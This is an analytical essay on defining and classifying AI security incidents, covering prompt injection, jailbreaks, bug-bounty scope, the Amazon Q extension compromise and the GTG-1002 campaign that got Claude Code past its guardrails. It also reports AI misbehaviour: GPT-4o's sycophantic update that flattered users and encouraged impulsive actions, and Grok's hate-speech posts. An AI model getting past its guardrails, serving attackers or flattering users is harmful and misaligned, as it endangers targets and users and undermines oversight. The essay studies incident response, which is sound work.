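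Their definition also covers evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. In one well-known case, researchers altered stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs. An attacker who did this to a real car would not need access to its computer. Bieringer and colleagues likewise treat evasion as an attack on integrity, which they define as the accuracy and completeness of the system, following an ISO standard.

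One argument for the narrow reading compares the assistant to a clerk. If the supplier had fooled a human clerk with a forged letter of approval, the company would have suffered fraud, but few people would conclude that its accounting system had lost integrity. The usual answer would be that the assistant is part of the computer system and the clerk is not. That is a sound reading of the definition, but it means the same deception becomes a security incident when a company replaces a clerk with software.

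The broad reading also requires someone to decide what a system's "intended objectives" are. This is fairly easy for software that reads road signs but harder for a shopping assistant, because the product pages it reads are supposed to influence its recommendations. Hidden text instructing the assistant to recommend a certain kettle is an attack, while ordinary advertising copy is not. But reasonable people could disagree about whether it is an attack when a seller writes false claims in a style he knows will sway language models.

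For an integrity violation, the full text of the classification requires "deliberate interference" in predictive systems and an attacker in generative ones, and it excludes inaccuracy that arises without adversarial use. Two identical false summaries can therefore be classified differently if someone deliberately caused only one of them. A slide presentation by Vassilev on the same classification shortens integrity violations to "Cause incorrect model output", which, taken alone, would make every model mistake a loss of integrity.

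The broad reading is still better for attacks. Under the narrow reading, a company whose assistant was following a stranger's instructions would have no incident until those instructions endangered a file or a service. The accountant may pay a false invoice long before that. Raunak and Cihon also seem to prefer the broad reading, since they list prompt injection as an example without requiring that it expose or alter stored data. The broad reading does depend on evidence of outside interference, which may be hard to find.

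### Malicious code in the Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 someone put malicious code into an extension that Amazon distributed for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The extension adds Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The main account is *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), which Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, published on 23 July and updated two days later.

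The extension's source code is public, but only people and programs with the right credentials can change it. AWS found that an access token, a credential that software uses in place of a password, had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the source, and an automatic process included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove any installed copies.

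A syntax error stopped the malicious code from working. AWS said that this kept it from changing "any services or customer environments". *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry on the flaw from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, reports that the code ran when a programmer opened the extension, but that the error made its call to the Amazon Q command-line tool fail. AWS described the code as "unsuccessful in executing", so the two accounts differ on whether it ran at all, but both indicate that it had no effect.

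This was a compromise even on the narrow reading of integrity, because someone without authority changed stored code. The incident had begun by the time of that change, before any customer downloaded the code. A test that required actual harm would exclude it, while one that included possible harm would probably count it, though someone would first have to decide whether code that could not work could ever have hurt anyone. If the attacker had checked the code more carefully, the same security failure might have harmed customers.

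CERT.hr gives the flaw a base severity score of 4.0 out of 10, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability.

The classification is less clear for a customer who had installed version 1.84.0. Unauthorised code was on the customer's computer, which is arguably a small loss of integrity too. But if the code could not do anything, the customer's files were never in much danger, and many security teams would record it as a near-miss.

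This account relies largely on AWS, which had an interest in reporting that no customer was affected. AWS published a digital fingerprint of the faulty version so that outsiders could confirm they were examining the same file. The record in the GCVE vulnerability database describes the script as "inert", but it lists Amazon as the responsible organisation, so it is not independent confirmation.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attacker altered or deceived the model behind Amazon Q. The weak point was a credential with too many permissions, a flaw that could occur in any software project. The extension is presumably part of "the AI system", so the case still meets the JCDC's definition. An AI cybersecurity incident therefore need not involve a weakness specific to AI.

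### What a report of an attack should contain

Bieringer and colleagues think it is important to separate cases like this one from attacks that exploit the model itself. They argue that existing reporting methods, both from cybersecurity and from efforts to record harm caused by AI, are "doomed to fail" for AI security.

They criticise harm-based reporting for leaving out information. A common reporting format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has 29 fields for AI incidents, including who was harmed and how. None focuses on the attacker or the weakness they exploited. A security team reading such a report would learn that something bad had happened elsewhere, but not how to prevent it from happening again.

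Conventional security reporting records flaws in specific software, which the maker can usually fix. It suits AI less well, because many weaknesses in AI are common to almost all models and often have no reliable fix. Bieringer and colleagues therefore see little use in recording again that models are open to evasion. They want reports to show which known weaknesses attackers are exploiting, and how, so that developers can test against those methods.

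They recommend that a report on an AI security incident include:

- the root cause, if anyone can establish it, and the steps the attacker took;
- whether the attacker exploited the AI or got around ordinary security measures;
- the exact version of each model and dataset involved;
- the system's intended use, because the same error can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. Confusing red with green matters far more in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

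Companies may refuse to share a model or its data because both are trade secrets. One proposed solution is to identify how an attack works and demonstrate it on a public model. If a certain kind of input makes a private model repeat its training data, for example, researchers could try the same kind of input on an open one. This works only if the company has found the real cause, and Bieringer and colleagues concede that finding it may be impossible. Even after finding a poisoned example in the training data, a developer may be unable to prove that it caused the model's behaviour.

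The number of attacks is another difficulty. Each malicious input can be a separate attack, so a popular service may face far more attacks than a conventional security process can handle. Bieringer and colleagues call for a simple reporting process and suggest that organisations share malicious inputs in batches, which would also give developers time to strengthen their defences. They want an independent third party to oversee the reporting.

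"Doomed to fail" seems too strong. Most of these recommendations would add fields or change procedures in existing systems, and NIST has chosen to adapt its current guidance. The Amazon Q flaw also fitted the conventional system, since it had a catalogue number, an affected version and a corrected version. The argument is more convincing for prompt injection, where there may be no corrected version to install.

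Their definition of an incident differs from the JCDC's in two ways. They count an occurrence that "actually or potentially" jeopardises security, as FIPS 200 does, but they limit AI security incidents to those caused by attacks. They also want reports to cover weaknesses that testers find in planned exercises. The JCDC would exclude most such exercises because the testers have lawful authority. Excluding them is reasonable for a team deciding whether to start an emergency response, but a shared database that did so would lose useful information.

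The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, widens the term much further. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) defines AI incidents by listing types. The summary lists four groups: failures of performance and robustness, security vulnerabilities, problems of ethics and bias, and misuse. A later list of "AI security incidents" includes data poisoning and model theft, but also harmful answers to harmless questions, cultural bias, and an AI agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks".

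Many of these involve no attacker, and some would meet neither the compromise test nor the policy test. The curtain example has no obvious victim either. The summary also includes lack of explainability, which is hard to call an occurrence because it is a lasting characteristic of a system.

Monitoring so many things is useful because a decline in a model's accuracy may come from poisoned data or from an innocent change in what customers ask, and an analyst cannot tell which at first. The framework therefore recommends recording system prompts, user inputs, raw outputs and any calls to outside tools. The raw outputs matter because a model may respond differently when an investigator repeats the same input. The records may be the only evidence of a prompt injection that altered no stored data. But many of the items on the Coalition's list are better described as adverse events that deserve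 investigation than as incidents. The analyst still has to "confirm security incident status" during initial triage in the framework's response plan, and a test would be more useful for that than a list of types.

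## Jailbreaks and prohibited use

The Coalition for Secure AI includes misuse in its list of AI incidents, but misuse is harder to classify than a break-in. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has an ordinary account. They get an answer the provider did not want to give, but the provider's files, weights and software are unchanged.

Suppose a customer uses a chatbot hosted on the provider's computers to write a letter purportedly from a bank's fraud department, asking people to confirm their passwords. The provider prohibits fraud in its usage rules and trained the model to refuse such requests, but the customer found a way past the refusal.

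### The letter under each test

On the narrow reading of integrity, the letter is not a compromise because the customer altered nothing the provider had stored. The broad reading also covers a system's behaviour and seems to describe a jailbreak well, but even Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks as misuse rather than integrity violations.

A provider's permission to send messages does not cover every result of sending them, so a paying customer could still compromise a system that way. A visitor to an online shop may type in the search box, but if his text makes the database show him other people's orders, he has breached confidentiality. A better reason than permission for treating the letter differently is that the model composed it on request, whereas the orders were other people's restricted information.

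A jailbreak could breach confidentiality if the answer contained restricted information. Developers disagree about when this applies to their own secrets. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems does not count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. The argument is weaker for dangerous general knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, because the provider restricts what its service will explain but does not control the information, much of which may be in a library.

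Some jailbreaks meet the compromise test on any reading. In a 2024 blog post, Microsoft distinguished harmful content shown only to the user who asked for it from a jailbreak that triggers automated actions or gives access to data without authorisation. If a chatbot had access to a bank's customer records and a user jailbroke it to see a stranger's, that would be an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

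The policy test gives a clearer result, since Congress named acceptable use policies in the statute. A provider's policy may contain two rules, one against bypassing guardrails and another against uses such as fraud. The customer with the bank letter breaks both. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a rude limerick breaks only the first. A swindler who asks for a polite payment reminder and sends it to people who owe nothing breaks only the second, because the request never triggers a guardrail.

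If subparagraph (B) covers every acceptable use policy, all three are incidents. If it covers only usage rules that protect security, there is a stronger case for counting the limerick as an incident than the payment reminder, because the rule against bypassing guardrails protects one of the system's controls, while the rule against fraud protects strangers' money. This is an odd result because the reminder, unlike the limerick, could cost somebody their savings.

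Whether a use is prohibited can also depend on its purpose. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Under such a policy, a fraudster and a novelist could send the same request, and only the fraudster would be breaking the rules. The provider's logs show the request and the answer, but may not show which of the two people sent the request.

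Under a strict harm test, the letter is an incident only once it causes harm, and the customer may never send it. A wider test that also counts harm that could have happened requires judging what the jailbreak added, and anyone who can write a business letter could have written this one without AI.

### McGregor's guardrail rule

Sean McGregor directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, divides the field into security incidents, where the AI system is the target; misuse, which he described as intentional harms; and accidents and malfunctions, which cause unintentional harm. Misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails", he wrote, and he counts it as a security incident when a hosted model serves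 a request it was "not supposed to" serve.

The rule makes sense if a guardrail is a security control like any other. Someone who picks a company's lock has bypassed its control over who may enter, even if the room is empty. A successful jailbreak would then also be a "failure of controls" and so an event under the ISO/IEC standard, but it would be an incident there only if it could harm the organisation or its operations.

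Some of the rule's appeal may be practical. McGregor observed that companies need to catalogue accidents to improve their products, but the same records bear on product liability, which makes collecting them politically difficult. He considered security technically harder but "commercially simpler", because companies already collaborate on it. If jailbreaks count as security incidents, companies can share information about them through existing channels. As an example in the security group, he used Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter in 2016 after users goaded it.

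The slides are brief and don't define "not supposed to." It could mean that the provider's written policy forbids the request, or that the provider built a guardrail against it. These differ when a provider bans fraud in its terms but does nothing to stop the model from helping with it, or when a badly tuned filter blocks harmless questions that the terms allow. The second reading is more natural because the heading mentions guardrails. It also keeps the rule close to security, where the usual concern is whether a control failed.

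### One request to three models

The bank letter shows how much the rule depends on the provider. In the table below, the same person asks three models for the same letter and gets it each time. The third model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights so that anyone can run it on their own computer.

| Test | Hosted model with a guardrail | Hosted model with no rule against the request | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
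|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise test | No on the narrow reading, disputed on the broad one | No | No |
| Policy test | Yes, through the acceptable use policy | Only if the request breaks a law | Only if it breaks a law or, arguably, the model's licence |
| McGregor's rule | Security incident | No security incident | No security incident |
| Harm test | Depends on what happens to the letter | The same | The same |

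The second model's provider may be careless, but the service did what its operator allowed. The policy test might still apply because subparagraph (B) also mentions violations of law, and preparing a fraud can be a crime. On a literal reading, the request could therefore be an incident even though the provider wrote no rule against it. A response team would find this reading hard to apply because it would have to decide whether a customer had committed a crime before classifying a log entry.

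The third model has no host, and its user is also its operator. He has lawful authority over his own computer, and if he removes the model's trained refusals, he is changing his own copy. Some developers include usage rules in the licence for their weights, but they cannot see when a user breaks those rules on his own machine. Raunak and Cihon list training an uncensored copy as misuse, but under their definition it would count as an incident only if it caused harm.

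The people who receive the letter are in the same danger in all three cases. The rule therefore cannot measure how dangerous AI misuse is, and a provider could reduce its number of security incidents by removing guardrails. NIST's 2012 definition, which depended on an organisation's policies, had the same weakness. McGregor's rule works better as a test for the provider's response team, which needs to know when one of its controls has failed. An organisation that tracks fraud across the economy would need to count the letters that reached victims, whichever model wrote them.

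### What the developers accept as security reports

Large AI developers mostly classify jailbreaks differently from McGregor, judging by their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI opened a programme for safety problems in March 2026, alongside its existing one for security. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes one that pays for certain jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* covers the rules Google introduced in October 2025.

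| Company | Treated as a security matter | Sent to another channel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to features, data or functions beyond a user's permissions | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and evasion of account bans go to the safety programme; some jailbreaks go to private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Technical flaws in its information systems, such as SQL injection | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats go to the model safety programme |
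| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or copy a model's parameters | Jailbreaks and other content problems go to the feedback tools inside each product |
| Microsoft | Manipulation of a model that has a security impact, such as stealing another user's data | Harmful content, which it judges in or out of scope without a severity rating |

The first column is close to the compromise test. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. OpenAI instead accepts reports of hijacked agents under its safety programme, if the attack works at least half the time. The companies therefore classify some attacks differently, but they agree that an unwanted answer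 in the user's own conversation isn't enough for an ordinary security report.

Google has explained in the most detail why it leaves jailbreaks out. Its 2024 review of the first year gave three reasons. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is difficult to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Finally, a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so fixing all of them may be impossible. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), published when Google launched the current programme, added that in-product feedback records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

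Only the first of Google's three original reasons bears directly on whether a jailbreak is an incident. The other two are reasons a reward programme would struggle with jailbreaks. A company can refuse to pay for a report of a jailbreak and still open an incident when it finds the same jailbreak in its logs. Google said that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that it was working on better defences against them.

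It is a similar mistake to argue that a jailbreak is not an incident because jailbreaks are already a known weakness. Bieringer and colleagues, whose paper McGregor co-wrote, distinguish four terms. A weakness is a type of flaw, a vulnerability is that flaw in a particular system, an attack is a threat carried out, and a security incident is an occurrence that endangers a system's security. Jailbreaks in general are a weakness that would be pointless to report again, but each use of one is an occurrence and can be a security incident. Likewise, a theft of customer records through SQL injection is an incident even though security specialists have known about SQL injection for decades.

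The objection that jailbreaks are a content problem is stronger. If the only result is text shown to the person who asked for it, the provider has lost no data or service, so the usual steps of incident response, such as expelling the intruder and recovering files, mostly do not apply. The provider can suspend the account and adjust the guardrail, but that work belongs to the people who train the model.

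### The exception for universal jailbreaks

Two of the four companies nevertheless pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that reliably gets policy-breaking answers to a wide range of questions. The answers must also contain detailed harmful information about biological threats. OpenAI runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks on biological risks and has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

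These programmes make sense if the developers see a universal jailbreak as a failure of the whole control. A universal jailbreak makes the guardrail nearly useless against anyone who knows the method, whereas a narrow one yields one answer. A company could reasonably treat the spread of a working universal jailbreak as an incident before finding any harmful answer, just as the payroll company treated its stolen administrator password. Both give access to much more than their holder has used so far.

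Developers also ask whether the answer was available elsewhere. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Microsoft's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content covers information that is not readily available to the public. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the current programme, excluded the use of AI to do something harmful that other tools already made possible. This condition applies part of the wider harm test, since a freely available answer adds little to what a criminal could already do.

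A dispute over a jailbreak interrupted access to two commercial models in June 2026. The US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, and because the company could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic added that the same level of capability was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

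In its defence, Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in describing the finding as minor, and its account does not establish how the government judged the risk. But the two sides had no agreed scale for judging severity. Anthropic (2026) afterwards called for a shared industry standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released a first version of such a standard for cybersecurity safeguards.

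Such a scale is compatible with Microsoft's advice that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own" if the scale and incident severity measure different things. Microsoft says severity should depend on the consequences of the whole event, while a jailbreak scale rates a method, much as security databases score software flaws before anyone exploits them. A universal jailbreak that a tester reports privately can be a very serious finding even though no incident occurred, and someone can use a narrow jailbreak to do great damage.

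### From a failed attempt to harmful use

People often use "jailbreak" to mean an attempt, a method or a successful result, which makes counts of jailbreaks hard to interpret. The bank letter can go through four stages, all of which are events under NIST's definition.

| Stage | Compromise test | Policy test | McGregor's rule | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | No | Possibly | Probably not | No |
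| An authorised tester gets the letter | No | No, within the terms of the test | Unclear | No |
| A stranger gets the letter | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Only in wider versions |
| The stranger uses it to steal passwords | Disputed at the provider, yes for accounts he enters | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone suffers harm |

A failed jailbreak attempt meets the policy test if the usage rules forbid trying to bypass guardrails. Otherwise, a determined user who keeps trying may still pose an imminent threat of violation. A provider with millions of users would have the same difficulty as the company that faces thousands of password guesses a day, so it would do better to log single refusals as events and look for patterns. McGregor's wording does not explicitly require the model to have complied, but a refusal means the guardrail worked, so it would be strange to call it a security incident.

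Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a version of its latest model with the live filters, but only for authorised testing. A tester who gets a forbidden answer there has done what the company asked. If he later uses the same method on his own account to write a real phishing letter, he has no more permission than any other customer. McGregor's rule has no exception for testing. It needs one, because otherwise a developer that tests its guardrails thoroughly would cause most of its own security incidents.

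Some people find jailbreaks without joining a programme. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) provides a form for anyone to submit a universal jailbreak related to biological threats. It is unclear whether the form gives finders permission in advance. On a strict reading of the policy test, the violation happened when the model answered, before any report. A company that wants such reports has good reason to record the finding as a vulnerability and not penalise the finder, unless something suggests they used the answer.

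The difference between the third and fourth stages matters to the victims, but the provider can rarely observe it, because it sees the letter leave its service but cannot see the inbox where it arrives. If the provider waits for proof of harm, it may leave the account open while the customer writes fifty more letters. Security teams do not wait for damage after a password theft for the same reason. This favours treating a stranger's successful jailbreak as an incident when the guardrail protects against something serious, and only logging it when the result is minor, such as a rude limerick.

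### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign that used its AI programming agent, Claude Code. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group got past the model's guardrails and used it against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

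Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's report is the main source for these events and does not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check how many intrusions succeeded or how much of the work the model did.

For Anthropic, the provider, the campaign was an incident under the policy test from the first prohibited request that Claude carried out. It was also a security incident under McGregor's rule, because Claude was a hosted model with guardrails against this use. But Anthropic did not report that the group had broken into its systems, changed the model's weights or read other customers' data. Unless a bypassed guardrail counts as a loss of integrity, Anthropic's own system was not compromised, so the campaign fails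 the compromise test and falls outside the JCDC's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident.

Raunak and Cihon would put the campaign in their other category, "AI-induced incidents". Their examples of misuse include a close match, a state actor that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. Their working definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm", so the incident would begin with the first damage to a target, which could be later than the first forbidden request. A provider that used this definition to decide when to act would have to wait until a user had broken into a network.

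Anthropic did not report that the group had stolen the accounts it used from other customers, so the simplest assumption is that the attackers controlled accounts of their own. In that case the accounts were secure in the ordinary sense, because their passwords stayed secret and only their holders controlled them. The account holders themselves broke the rules, and no innocent customer had an incident to report. If the group had instead taken over a small company's account, that company would have suffered a compromise, perhaps with a large computing bill, and investigators reading the logs would at first have suspected the wrong party.

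The classification is simple for the organisations that the group entered, because someone without lawful authority had access to their systems. That meets the compromise test whether a person or a model typed the commands. AI served the attacker here, which is one of the roles that Nelson distinguished. The victims' response teams would have had to close the same accounts and search the same logs as after a manual break-in, though perhaps faster. Targets that kept the group out faced at most an imminent danger, and the failed attacks on them would be near misses under NIS2.

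One campaign therefore produced a policy violation at Anthropic, compromises at a few organisations, and failed attacks at most of the others. A database of AI misuse might list the campaign once, while national cybersecurity agencies could receive a separate report from every organisation that lost data. Both counts would be correct, but adding them would count the same campaign several times.

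## Bad outputs without an attacker

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old, and the chatbot recommends an adult dose. The question is innocent, and nobody has planted instructions or poisoned the training data. The pharmacy's files are still secret, unaltered and available. Integrity was not compromised under the narrow reading, or under the broad reading in NIST's catalogue of attacks, which requires deliberate interference. The answer can therefore be an incident under the federal definition only through the policy test, on the grounds that it broke a rule.

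*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents an analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. This figure probably overstates the share of AI failures without an attacker, since journalists rarely hear of a stolen model or a poisoned dataset, and the collection ends before chatbots became widely popular.

Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a security conference in 2026 that companies have no shared definition of an AI incident. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes him as saying, "There may be no attacker here." He forecast that internal violations of company policy would cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. That figure includes oversharing of information and unacceptable use by staff as well as "misguided AI behavior", so it does not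 show how often the AI itself is at fault. Porter also said that in such cases the system is behaving as the company authorised it to, which makes it harder to say which policy it has violated.

### Four kinds of rule

A bad output can break several kinds of rule, and they bind different people.

| Rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and courts | People and organisations | A shop's chatbot misstates customers' legal right to a refund |
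| Security policy | The deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the service | Its staff, contractors and systems | A clinic's chatbot shows one patient's record to another |
| Acceptable use policy | The operator of the service | Users | A user asks for a phishing letter and gets it |
| Behaviour specification | The model's developer | The developer's own staff, who train the model to follow it | A model flatters users when it should correct them |

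Subparagraph (B) of the federal definition mentions the first three. If "law" there means any law, the shop has an incident whenever its chatbot's answer breaches consumer law, and the response team gets a problem that only lawyers and customer service can solve. A narrower reading makes more sense here, in which "law" covers only laws that protect information and systems, such as privacy law.

Some bad outputs clearly violate security policies. The clinic's chatbot did so by disclosing restricted information, which also meets the compromise test, even if an ordinary bug caused it. The policy test adds cases in which no data leaked but someone ignored a procedure, for example by changing a chatbot's instructions without the required review.

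The parent followed the pharmacy's acceptable use policy, and the chatbot was not a user of the service. An AI agent with its own account is a harder case because it is more like a user.

Most bad outputs break a behaviour specification, a kind of rule the statute does not mention. OpenAI publishes one for its models, called the Model Spec. Most of a specification describes good answers, and a developer usually knows that its models will sometimes fall short. One could argue that such a document is still a policy, and that parts of it concern security, such as protecting private information. But treating every departure from it as a violation of a "security policy" would make the word "security" redundant.

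A developer's specification can still become relevant if a deployer adopts part of it. A bank might include in its security policy the developer's rule that the assistant must never reveal one customer's balance to another. An answer that reveals a balance this way would then violate the bank's own policy. The pharmacy could likewise add a rule that its chatbot may quote doses only from approved leaflets, but that rule protects children, and filing it under "security" does not make it a security rule. On the better reading, the wrong dose is therefore not an incident under the federal definition, however dangerous it was.

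### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. It caused two scandals within eight weeks, and xAI gave a different explanation for each.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began commenting on "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change violated its internal policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. Newsday (2025) reports that the person was an xAI employee.

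On this account, the May episode was an incident under both tests. Someone without authority altered the prompt, which is stored information, so there was a loss of integrity even on the narrow reading. The employee also broke the code review procedure. A rule about who may change a live system is a normal part of security policy, though one could object that code review is quality control instead.

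The change to the prompt was the incident, regardless of what Grok wrote afterwards. If the employee had changed the prompt by the same route to correct Grok's spelling, that would also have been an incident, even though nobody outside the company would have noticed.

The July episode began at about 11 p.m. on the 7th, when xAI updated code that Grok depended on. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's usual ones. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it produced more hate speech in threads that were already full of it.

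xAI did not say that anyone had acted without permission. The strongest argument for calling the failure a compromise is that nobody had approved the old instructions, so adding them was an "improper" modification even though it was accidental. But the test for a compromise also requires that the danger arose "without lawful authority", and xAI's engineers had authority to update its software. The same problem arises when an honest mistake crashes a server.

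The policy test is no easier to meet. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the full statement, includes xAI's description of the tests it normally runs before it changes Grok. Skipping those tests would have violated a procedure, but xAI did not say whether its engineers had skipped them. It said only that it had since added new pre-release processes, which may mean that the old ones had a gap. Some of the posts may have broken the law in countries that ban hate speech. Apart from these possible violations, xAI described a system that had deviated from its "intended behavior" and "core values", which resembles a breach of a behaviour specification.

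A person reading X on either day would have seen a chatbot make unprompted, offensive racial claims. He could not have known from the posts that the first episode was a security incident and the second probably was not, because that depended on who had authority to change the software. The main source for that difference is xAI itself, and VentureBeat pointed out that the company had not explained exactly what had changed in May or how the change had passed its controls. If xAI had instead described the May change as an approved experiment that went badly, there would be little reason to call it a security incident.

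### Tay and the flattering update to GPT-4o

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting racist messages in 2016, falls between the two Grok cases. McGregor classed it as a security incident, which fits the broad reading of integrity because the users provoked it deliberately. It fits the narrow reading if their messages corrupted Tay's data by changing what it had stored and later repeated to other people, but not if Tay only replied in kind to each provocation.

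Tay's posts were public, unlike a jailbroken answer that only the requester sees, so users could direct its insults at other people. Grok's July posts were also public, and users had a part in them. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and the full statement gives "increased abusive usage" as xAI's reason for switching Grok off on X after about sixteen hours. But Engadget reports that some of the replies with Nazi references were unprompted. A response team looking at the posts that morning might reasonably have suspected an organised attack and would have needed the update history to learn otherwise.

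OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure in April 2025 that involved no hostile users. An update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

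OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

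OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI's testing could therefore miss harms that involved no attacker, as could a security definition that requires one.

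OpenAI made the update itself, and users could get flattering answers without breaking any rule. The only rule OpenAI said the model had broken was the Model Spec, which "explicitly discourages" sycophancy, a weaker standard than forbidding it.

| Case | The cause | Compromise test | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An employee changed the prompt without authority | Yes | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | The company's own update added old instructions | Doubtful | Not on xAI's account, unless the posts broke a law |
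| Tay, 2016 | Users provoked the chatbot | Disputed | Only if the users broke a law or a usage rule |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The company's own update rewarded agreeable answers | No | No |

OpenAI nevertheless did most of what a security team does during an incident. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched the early results over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then published a review of what had gone wrong. A company can respond quickly whether or not a failure meets the federal definition, but its staff need some rule for when to start.

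OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, which could affect how similar failures are classified in future. A manager who releases a model despite a formal block breaks a release procedure. If the company treats that procedure as part of its security controls, the release meets the policy test.

### What the Japan AI Safety Institute would add

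The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind. The institute is a government-backed body that works on AI testing and guidance for safe use. Its book copies the full federal definition of an incident, including the policy test, but defines "AI incident" separately. An AI incident occurs when a system's behaviour deviates from "ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways" and by more than society or the organisation will tolerate.

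This covers the July Grok posts and the GPT-4o update without requiring an attacker or a security policy. It doesn't cover a model that invents a citation in one answer out of several hundred, as its developer has told customers it will, because that behavior is expected. The institute adds that staff often can't tell at first that AI is involved, and many AI incidents will first appear to be ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

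The institute argues that existing guidance, including NIST's, misses abnormal AI behaviour for two reasons. The first is that responders may not be able to observe what caused a failure. Conventional monitoring works because engineers know in advance which components a system has and what each should log. An AI system may consult different documents and outside services for each answer, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. A team that has only the question and the answer may be unable to tell whether a false statement came from a bad document, a faulty outside service or the model itself.

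The second reason is that AI failures can be hard to contain. Responders usually isolate a server or close an account. When bad behaviour comes from a combination of a model, its data and other services, they may not know what to isolate, so they shut down the whole system.

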